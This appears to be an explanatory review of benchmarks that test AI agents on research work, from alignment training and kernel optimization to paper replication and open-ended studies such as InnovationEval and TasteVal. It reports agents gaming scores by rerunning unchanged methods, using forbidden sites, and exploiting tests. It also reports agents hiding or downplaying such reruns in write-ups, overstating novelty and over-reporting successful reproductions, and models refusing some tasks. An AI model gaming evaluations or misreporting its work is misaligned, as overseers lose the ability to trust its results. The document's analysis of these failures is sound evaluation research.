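The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. A method that closes 40% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth scores zero, whereas an ordinary mean would give it 30%. The agents also had to avoid significantly harming the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

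The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks at once was important because methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

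The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The geometric mean probably widened the gap, because an agent that saw one benchmark fail to improve could fix that in its next attempt and a researcher could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of repeated feedback than of who has better ideas.

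In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the value of human ideas more directly. They gave the agents in 30 new runs one human idea each as a starting point, and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, all the agents had read the same survey of published work, so both groups had access to human ideas.

The agents mostly refined known approaches. On the problem of models agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own better answers, building on a published technique. The range of ideas narrowed slightly during the runs while scores kept rising. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, benchmark scores were as good or better, but results on a broader behavioural test improved for one failure and worsened for another.

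Cheating was rarer than in the CIFAR-10 contest, though it took a similar form. The monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure, but Chen and colleagues did not report any of the flagged methods as best.

### What people still supply

Optimization is part of AI research. A faster kernel makes every later training run that uses it cheaper, and developers need training methods that make models less deceptive. The alignment results also extend beyond small models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which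 had Anthropic's full alignment training.

In each of these cases, however, people had chosen the problem and decided how to measure success. For the alignment study, they picked widely studied failures, checked each benchmark and wrote the rules against shortcuts. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, so it couldn't test hundreds of ideas. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

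*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much important alignment work is vague and hard to check. Agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. The August results are compatible with this argument. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason to study failures with fixed benchmarks, where errors are more likely to show up in the score.

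People may have to keep repairing even a fixed metric. KernelBench needed new tests and a faster reference program once models learned to exploit the old ones, and the CIFAR-10 evaluators had to regrade Fable's work by hand. The CIFAR-10 evaluators expected sound tasks to take more effort to set up as they become more complex, so they doubted that the models they tested could manage a project as large as training a leading language model from start to finish, even though one of those models had just broken a record.

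## Replicating published papers

In a replication task, the agent has to reproduce a paper's result using the paper's own method, whereas an optimization task allows any method that raises the score.

### How PaperBench works

In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues give the agent a machine-learning paper and a short document in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities. The agent then writes all the code from scratch, including one script that should run every experiment. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs in which agents used a forbidden site.

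When the agent finishes, the evaluators copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there, which helps separate results the code produced from results the agent typed in. A language model then grades the work against a rubric the agent never sees.

The rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper, and it branches into narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. One of these narrowest requirements is that the code sorts a reward signal into 32 bins. The judge marks each of them as a pass or a fail. The score for a broader requirement is the weighted average of the scores below it.

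The final entries come in three types. A code entry passes if the code looks correct, an execution entry passes if the script ran the experiment, and a result entry passes if the output agrees with the paper's finding.

Suppose a paper proposes a new model and shows that it beats an older one. The rubric might have two branches, one for building the model (40% of the weight) and one for comparing it with the older model (60%).

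| Requirement | Type | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder follows the paper | Code | 13.3% | Pass |
| The decoder follows the paper | Code | 13.3% | Pass |
| The training objective follows the paper | Code | 13.3% | Fail |
| The comparison script follows the paper | Code | 15% | Pass |
| The script ran the comparison | Execution | 15% | Pass |
| The new model beats the old one | Result | 30% | Fail |

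The passes add up to 56.7%. If the comparison script had crashed, the score would have been 41.7%. The agent in this example reproduced none of the paper's findings, so the score doesn't measure the share of findings reproduced.

### Scores by type of requirement

In the main experiment in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 21.0%. It used BasicAgent, a scaffold that lets the model stop at any point. Most models stopped early, so Starace and colleagues also tried IterativeAgent, which removes that option and prompts the model to work one step at a time. IterativeAgent raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%.

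| | Code | Execution | Result | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Researchers, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The agents earned nearly all of their points for code that they wrote but failed to get working. Of the 8,316 final entries in the 20 rubrics, 44% are about code, 49% about execution and 7% about results, but the entries have different weights. Claude scored 21.0% overall despite getting almost nothing for execution and results. Code must therefore account for nearly 60% of the weight, so an agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it would score more than half marks.

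The mix of requirements also affects the ranking. With BasicAgent, Claude was well ahead of o1 on code but behind it on execution. In a rubric with only those two types, o1 would have scored higher if execution had more than about 80% of the weight.

The human scores come from eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each paper, and the one who had made the most progress after a week carried on. After 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers, compared with 26.6% for o1. This comparison favours the researchers because it uses the best of three human attempts but o1's average. On a set of four papers, o1 was ahead at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour. The researchers overtook it after about a day, though even they matched only 9% of the results.

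### Scores by paper and topic

PaperBench's rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 entries, including branches. Weighting papers by rubric size instead of equally would still have little effect on these scores, because the long rubrics weren't much easier or harder than the short ones. The average for o1 with IterativeAgent would stay at about 24%, and Claude's would rise from 19.8% to 21.5%. The 19.8% is the average of the scores that Starace and colleagues list for each paper, and it is slightly below their headline figure.

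Both models did best on papers about probabilistic methods, where o1 averaged 33% and Claude 30%. o1 and Claude averaged 21% and 14% on language-model papers, and 18% and 14% on deep reinforcement learning papers. But these averages cover only three or four papers each, and scores vary more within a topic than between topics. Two of the probabilistic papers are about the same problem, working out a simulator's settings from its output. o1 scored 47% on one, its best result on any paper, and 15% on the other.

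The rubrics also differ in what they test. For a paper on how language models forget, 95% of the rubric's final entries are about code, while for a paper on physics-informed networks, 92% are about execution. An agent equally good at both subjects could therefore get very different scores on the two papers.

### Leaving out execution

Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 on one PaperBench paper for 12 hours cost $400 in model fees, plus $66 for the judge, or about $9,300 for all 20 papers. They therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the script and the judge grades only the code entries. The agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

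The submission in the example above would score 87% on this variant instead of 57%, as long as both branches kept their weights. It would still score 87% if the comparison script had crashed.

With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, which grades only code, and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its code was no better on Code-Dev, since it also met 43.3% of the code requirements in the full version. The 19 extra points came from dropping the other requirements, which it had nearly always failed. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code-only score explains about 23% of the variation in the full score.

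The code-only score also relies on the judge's marks for code entries, which are its least accurate. Starace and colleagues used F1 to measure the judge's agreement with human graders. A perfect score is 1, and random marking gets about 0.45. The judge scored 0.94 on result entries but 0.72 on code entries, probably because it is hard to tell whether code is correct without running it.

### PaperBench scores in 2026

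Several different tests are now called PaperBench. In August 2026, Qwen published PaperBench scores of 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. According to a note below the table, these are Code-Dev scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. They are not comparable with the 21.0% from 2025. A better baseline is o1's 43.4%, although the scaffold and judge were different.

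That is still a large improvement in writing research code, and it leaves little room for more. Some of it could be memorization, because the original code for almost all 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned it in training. It is hard to infer from these scores how well the 2026 models would do on the full benchmark. On the line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's results, a Code-Dev score of 93% corresponds to a full score of 47%, but o1 seldom got its code to run, and newer models may do so much more often.

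Researchers can confuse scores from the two versions. *ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a scaffold for replicating papers, reports an average Code-Dev score of 73.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain of 53.9 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent. But the baseline of 19.8 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score on the full benchmark. That model met 35.4% of the code requirements, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 38 points, some of which comes from using a newer model.

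Code-Dev, the code-only version, is popular partly because it costs less. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites cost as its reason for using Code-Dev, and uses GPT-4o mini as the judge. In Starace and colleagues' tests, that model's F1 on code entries was only 0.59.

Other evaluations use fewer papers. In its December 2025 report on GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used the ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses five papers and the code-only version to test whether agents do better with access to code from related papers. With this access, the average score for o3-mini with BasicAgent rose by 6.7 points. The score on one paper, about how training makes language models less toxic, rose by 24.3 points and accounted for almost three-quarters of the average gain. The score on a paper about reinforcement learning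 didn't improve. A different set of five papers could have made access to related code look nearly useless or far more valuable.

### With and without the authors' code

PaperBench always withholds the authors' code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, into three tiers according to what their authors had released, and compared them. In the Run tier, the authors had released their code, data and trained model. In the Retrain tier, the trained model was missing, so the agent had to train it. In the Reimplement tier, there was no code, so the agent had to write it from the paper.

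Each task has a single target, a result from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. For one paper, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% at classifying satellite images. The agent gets the target and up to 96 hours on an H100 GPU, and has to reach the number, within a set tolerance, in an experiment it runs itself. Claude Sonnet 5 then traces each reported number back to the run that produced it and can recalculate it from the raw output. Its verdicts had an F1 of 0.82 against those of human graders.

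| | Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Retrain | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| Reimplement | 33 | 12% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of the 100 papers overall. Salunkhe and colleagues made the tiers equal in size to measure each one equally well, but of the conference papers they classified, 33% belonged in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement, and the rest were unsuitable. Weighting the results by those proportions would give a success rate of 30%. A suite with only Reimplement papers, which is closest to PaperBench's design, would give 12%.

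These numbers understate what the best agents could do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Each agent also had only one attempt at each paper. The difference between Run and Reimplement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Run and Retrain could be.

Lack of computing power doesn't explain most of the failures. Failed attempts used 29% of their compute budget on average. On the papers with the largest budgets, agents used 6% and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually checked their work this way before using much GPU time.

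The 41% for papers with everything released looks low next to results on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun a paper's original code. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent in 2024 scored 21% on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks. A late-2025 model scored 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. The higher scores come from stronger models, but CORE-Bench also includes only papers whose code is known to reproduce the results. RECLAIM has no such filter, so its agents also face missing packages and settings that contradict the paper.

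### Replication outside machine learning

Much of science relies on specialised simulators, and a simulation can run without errors but still represent the wrong physical system. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) tests agents on this kind of work with 93 papers from 12 research areas. Eight of the areas are in radio engineering or optics, and the others are chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics.

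The agent gets the paper, a description of the experiment and the simulator that the field uses, and has between 4 and 72 hours. Wu and colleagues then delete all its output, rerun its work without internet access and grade only what the rerun produces. The score is a weighted share of the requirements met, as in PaperBench, but they also count how often an agent scores above 90%, which they treat as a full reproduction.

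| Agent | Average score | Full reproductions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5.4% |

The table shows six of the ten agents. Opus 5 replaced the Fable models on the 12–14% of tasks they refused. Of the 93 papers, 71 were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents.

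Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5 by four points in Qwen's code-only test but trails it by 11 points here. The tests differ in subjects and scaffolds as well as scoring, so the reversal can't be attributed to execution alone. But it shows that a high code-only score is a poor guide to replication in general.

On average, the ten agents earned 63% of the marks for setting up the model, 62% for running it and 43% for validation, which means analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. In PaperBench in 2025, agents rarely got as far as running their experiments. The newer agents usually run them but often can't confirm the finding. In one task on an optical coupler, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution and 42% for validation.

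The ten agents averaged 84% in computational materials science and 34% in radio-frequency filters, a much larger gap than the one between the best and worst agents. GPT-6 Astra led in six areas and the two Fable models in three each. But an area has only about eight tasks on average, and different areas use different software. An agent might do badly on filters because it can't operate the simulator well, even if it understands the physics.

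Other tests outside machine learning have also been hard. On ReplicationBench (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, the best agent averaged 22%, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model now more than a year old. On PRBench (2026), which uses physics papers, no agent reproduced a whole paper.

### Replication as a test of research ability

Replication covers a large part of what researchers do, including reading closely, filling in missing details, getting software to work and finding out why an experiment failed. But someone else has already chosen the question, had the idea and shown that it works. *NatureBench* points out that benchmarks built from papers test whether agents can recover known findings. Even a perfect score would not show whether the agent could have come up with any of those findings itself.

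Knowing the expected result also makes the work easier. If a paper reports 79% and the agent gets 60%, the difference shows that something is wrong, and the agent can keep looking. In new research, 60% might be the true answer. RECLAIM suggests that agents would struggle to tell, because the agents it tested misjudged their own results even though they had a number to compare them with. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful reproductions, of which the grader confirmed at most 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 successes when the grader found 27.

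Wu and colleagues argue that AI should be able to reproduce known science before anyone trusts it to discover new science. Failure at replication is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that an agent can't do original work. A researcher who can't get someone else's method to work can often choose another. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on NatureBench when it chose its own method than when it had to follow the paper's. Replication tests whether an agent can carry out a particular experiment faithfully, which MLE-bench and similar suites don't measure. This ability matters if people want to delegate their own experiments to an agent.

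Scientists also replicate papers to find wrong results, but these benchmarks would count an agent as having failed if it correctly showed that a published result doesn't hold. In RECLAIM, 76 attempts followed the paper's method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare them with, so they couldn't tell how many of the misses were due to the agent, random variation, different hardware, or errors in the paper.

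## Open-ended research tasks

In an open-ended task, the agent must supply something that other benchmarks provide, such as the method, the measure of success or the standard for a finished answer. Agents have done badly on most of these tasks. The main exception is a test of how well they choose experiments, on which the best model beat human experts.

### Finding a withheld method

ResearchGym leaves only the method open. The agent has to beat older techniques without seeing the source paper's own. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose five papers from 1,387 that leading conferences singled out in 2025, and divided them into 39 sub-tasks. The papers cover reinforcement learning, learning new categories without forgetting old ones, matching images with text, processing materials-science text, and explaining a model's predictions about time series.

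GPT-5 had three runs per paper, each with 12 hours, one A100 GPU and $10 for model fees. It beat the best older technique on the paper's main sub-task in only one of the 15 runs. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

The successful run, on time series, also surpassed the paper's own solution on only one of two versions of the metric, scoring 0.589 against the paper's 0.463. On the other version it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the older technique's 0.573. The average ratio of its scores to the paper's still puts it 7% ahead.

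Normalised scores make the other runs look better than they were. On a scale where 1 is the paper's result, GPT-5 averaged 0.39, or 0.76 counting only its best run on each paper. But an agent that resubmitted the older techniques unchanged would have averaged about 0.95, because four of the five papers improved on them by less than 5%. GPT-5's best run on the forgetting problem scored 0.94, lower than the older technique would have scored unchanged.

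To separate poor ideas from poor execution, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran the agent again with a short description of each paper's main idea. The agent still did not beat any of the older techniques. On the reinforcement learning paper, its plan correctly described the idea of generating artificial training data, but its generator never produced any. The resulting system earned an average reward of 71, compared with about 4,100 for the paper's method.

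The agent's own ideas were also narrow. In more than 20 runs on the forgetting problem, every method followed the same recipe under a different name. Extending the best run on each paper by 12 hours and $10 did not lead to better methods.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, Claude 4 and other models of that generation. The agents showed promise on research tasks that mainly required code, but struggled with tasks about algorithms, where small mistakes can ruin the result. All 20 tasks concern language models, so the broad subject can't explain the difference. The agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results, even though they were often impatient and managed their resources badly.

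### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI that gave newer models far more computing power. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to post-train a language model, which means training it further after it has learned from a large body of text. They had no internet access.

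Epoch compared the two agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper. Both had to beat a strong older method, and Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement over that method each agent achieved.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it. But Sol's method made training much slower, and a slow method can look good after a given number of training steps yet lose to a faster one given the same time. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

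Both agents also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both write-ups overstated the novelty of existing ideas, so anyone relying on the work would have had to check it closely.

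As in ResearchGym, finding the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

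The two original contestants, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rank differently on a more measurable task, a contest to train a small language model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record and Sol closed 35.9%. InnovationEval covers only one paper, so it cannot establish that Sol is the better inventor, but it shows that a large lead on a speedrun need not carry over to a search for a new training method.

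### Answering a question without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) also removes the score. In its method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model fees, cloud GPUs and internet access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the tabular paper a 1, both clear rejections.

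The agent handled the engineering well. It repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened mainly to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agent to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also liked its literature review and found its first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

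The agent's problems began when it tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. It got weak results and gave up on its most ambitious ideas within ten hours. It had planned 42 hours of exploration for the personas question but settled on an approach after five. For the tabular question, a few detectors failed and the agent concluded that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

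A reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of redesigning the experiments. It also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a lenient automated tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Zhang and colleagues, who let agents choose their own questions in ResearchArena, also concluded that this tool could not be trusted by itself. They similarly found that the agents' papers scored poorly once reviewers could inspect the code and logs, and that computing power was not the main obstacle.

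Kirgis and colleagues' agent left more than half its budget for model fees unspent in both runs. To check whether the scaffold was the cause, they gave the tabular question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol instead spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate at scale or for writing. It did find real data, but it produced no new contribution and its experiments were again too small.

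Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not misrepresent their results. Subagents made up or misreported findings five times, but the main agent caught each case. It also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference is that rerunning an experiment can raise a numerical score but is less likely to impress an expert reading a paper.

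The grading has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

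These weaknesses matter less here than they would for borderline papers, because the scores were far below the standard for acceptance, the subagent also rejected the papers, and both papers exceeded the page limit. A more serious concern is that the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed to answer the question. This may have encouraged it to turn a few failed experiments into a sweeping negative result.

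Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's result there may understate what the underlying model could do.

FrontierML, a benchmark of 25 challenges from Synthetic Sciences, requires the agent to develop its own experiments and measures of progress. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell below the target when given 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs. The benchmark is a broader test than two papers, but the models' failure to reach the target is little evidence of how an expert would have done in the same time.

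### Choosing experiments better than experts

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well models choose experiments and learn from them. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn have kept the tasks private to prevent models from learning them, and have made public only an example that they didn't use.

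In that example, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error on good-quality text in all nine languages. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter the German.

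The model under test proposes experiments, and a fixed coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code, runs the experiments and reports back. The model receives a validation score for each submission, but a separate test score determines the result. Each run ends after 40 hours of H100 use or 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task. The experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

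The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

The expert's run and the model's run rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. If the expert finishes at 0.8 after 40 GPU-hours and the model first reaches 0.8 after 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean over runs and tasks.

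Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 GPU-hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier's 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task, so a different set of eight tasks could give a very different multiplier.

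The choice of measure strongly affects apparent progress. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months. Their final scores, measured relative to the expert and a simple baseline, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. These rates can differ because improvements usually get harder to find during a run. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better model can reach that score in half the time and still finish only a little ahead.

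Opus 5.5 had its advantage on a research problem that somebody else had chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn also found a weakness in how models judge evidence. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Why TasteVal looks so different

TasteVal tested newer models, which may account for much of the gap with ResearchGym, where GPT-5 was the main model. But Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to the best experts, while both of its papers in the shadow evaluations were clear rejections. Since the model was the same, that difference must come largely from the tasks.

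| Trial | Standard | Feedback during the run | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Techniques in published papers | Exact scores | One of 15 GPT-5 runs beat the older techniques |
| InnovationEval | One published method | Scores from its own training runs | 15% of the method's gain |
| Shadow evaluations | Judgement of the question's authors | Reviews by AI tools | 2 out of 6 |
| TasteVal | Best of at least two experts per task, under the same limits | Validation scores | The expert's score with 1/2.3 of the compute |

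The separate coding agent doesn't explain the contrast either. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as when a separate agent did the coding. It could also handle the code in the shadow evaluations. A separate coding agent would probably be more useful to older agents like the one in ResearchGym, which often failed to get a good idea to work.

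The availability of a score seems to matter more. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the validation data, the scores and how the grader calculated them. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts also had the score when they worked, and some of them might have slowed down just as much without it.

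The models adapted by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. This problem was harder in the shadow evaluations, where the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

But the agents in InnovationEval did badly even though they had a score to measure their progress and 75 times as many GPU-hours as a TasteVal run. They were compared with SDPO, a method that was published because it worked, whereas TasteVal's standard was what an expert could do in a few days. If most researchers who try to improve post-training find nothing as good as SDPO, an agent could match a typical researcher and still fail InnovationEval.

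In InnovationEval, ResearchGym and the shadow evaluations, no human team attempted the problems under the same limits as the agents. The results therefore show that agents fall short of successful published research, or of what its authors would accept, but not how far they fall short of a competent researcher who has six days and doesn't know the answer.

TasteVal also requires less originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the tested models' final submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained no new components either; 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. Since experts could set the standard without inventing anything, TasteVal can't show whether models could invent something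 when a task requires it.

Two studies examine the choice of ideas, which TasteVal leaves out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from language models with the papers that researchers in the same four areas later published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, even when they generated up to 17 times as many proposals. They were better at finding the directions people pursued than the concrete approaches. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, and a proposal that nobody pursued could still have been good.

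Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has models choose between paired AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Like *IdeaTaste*, the benchmark measures agreement with human preferences, not whether the research succeeded.

### Domain or form?

These trials differ in so many other ways that comparing them doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of task form very well. MLS-Bench is more useful because its tasks involve the same kind of work in 12 domains. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimiser or a loss function. The improvement must hold up in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

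*MLS-Bench* gives the agent working code for at least three strong human methods. On each metric, the worst of these methods scores 0, the best scores 50, and a perfect result scores 100 where one is possible. The benchmark takes a geometric mean across settings, so a method that fails completely in one setting scores zero overall. A limit on model size stops agents from improving the score just by building a larger network.

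The table compares the best human method with five agents, which could test their work up to three times. The human scores are mostly below 50 because the best overall method for a task may not be the best in every setting.

| Domain | Tasks | Best human method | Average of five agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization and theory | 13 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 50.1 |
| Language models | 18 | 43.7 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
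| Deep learning | 11 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 44.8 |
| Robotics | 12 | 41.7 | 29.8 | 45.6 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 14 | 41.3 | 28.4 | 36.6 |
| Trustworthy learning | 8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Vision and generation | 11 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 34.4 |
| Systems and efficiency | 10 | 45.6 | 29.8 | 41.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 | 35.2 | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| Time series | 10 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 34.7 |
| AI for science | 10 | 43.3 | 24.8 | 34.4 |
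| Structured and causal reasoning | 10 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 39.9 |

The domain clearly affects the scores. Under the same rules, the average agent trails the human methods by 2 points in optimization and theory and by 19 in structured and causal reasoning. But the average agent is behind in all 12 domains, and even the best agent is ahead in only four. Most agents would therefore score low on a suite of new-method tasks with almost any mix of domains.

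Comparisons within a subject also suggest that a task's form affects how well agents do. Agents often achieve large speedups when working on kernels or making models smaller, yet the average agent was 16 points behind on the systems tasks, which include such work. The lower of the two shadow-evaluation scores was for a question about tabular data, although tabular contests are among the easier ones for agents to win. Each comparison involves few tasks, and the tasks differ in more than their form.

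*MLS-Bench* tests the effect of form more directly by giving models the same task with instructions either to develop a new method or to make engineering improvements. The weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both, so the request for a new method doesn't seem to have been their main obstacle. But the number of tests and the restrictions on editing were the same under both prompts, so the comparison changed only part of the task's form.

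Feedback raised Opus 4.6's average score from 28.1 on its first test to 36.0 on its final submission, closing more than half of its gap to the human average of 42.6. But more searching soon stopped helping on the harder tasks. When an evolutionary search had access to only two of a task's three settings, its score on those two held steady or rose while its score on the hidden one fell.

The agents also had trouble deciding which experiments to run. On five language-model training tasks, *MLS-Bench* replaced two of the three full-size tests with an equivalent computing budget, which the agent could spend on smaller or shorter runs. Four of the five models did worse with this option. GPT-5.4, the only one to improve, used little of the budget.

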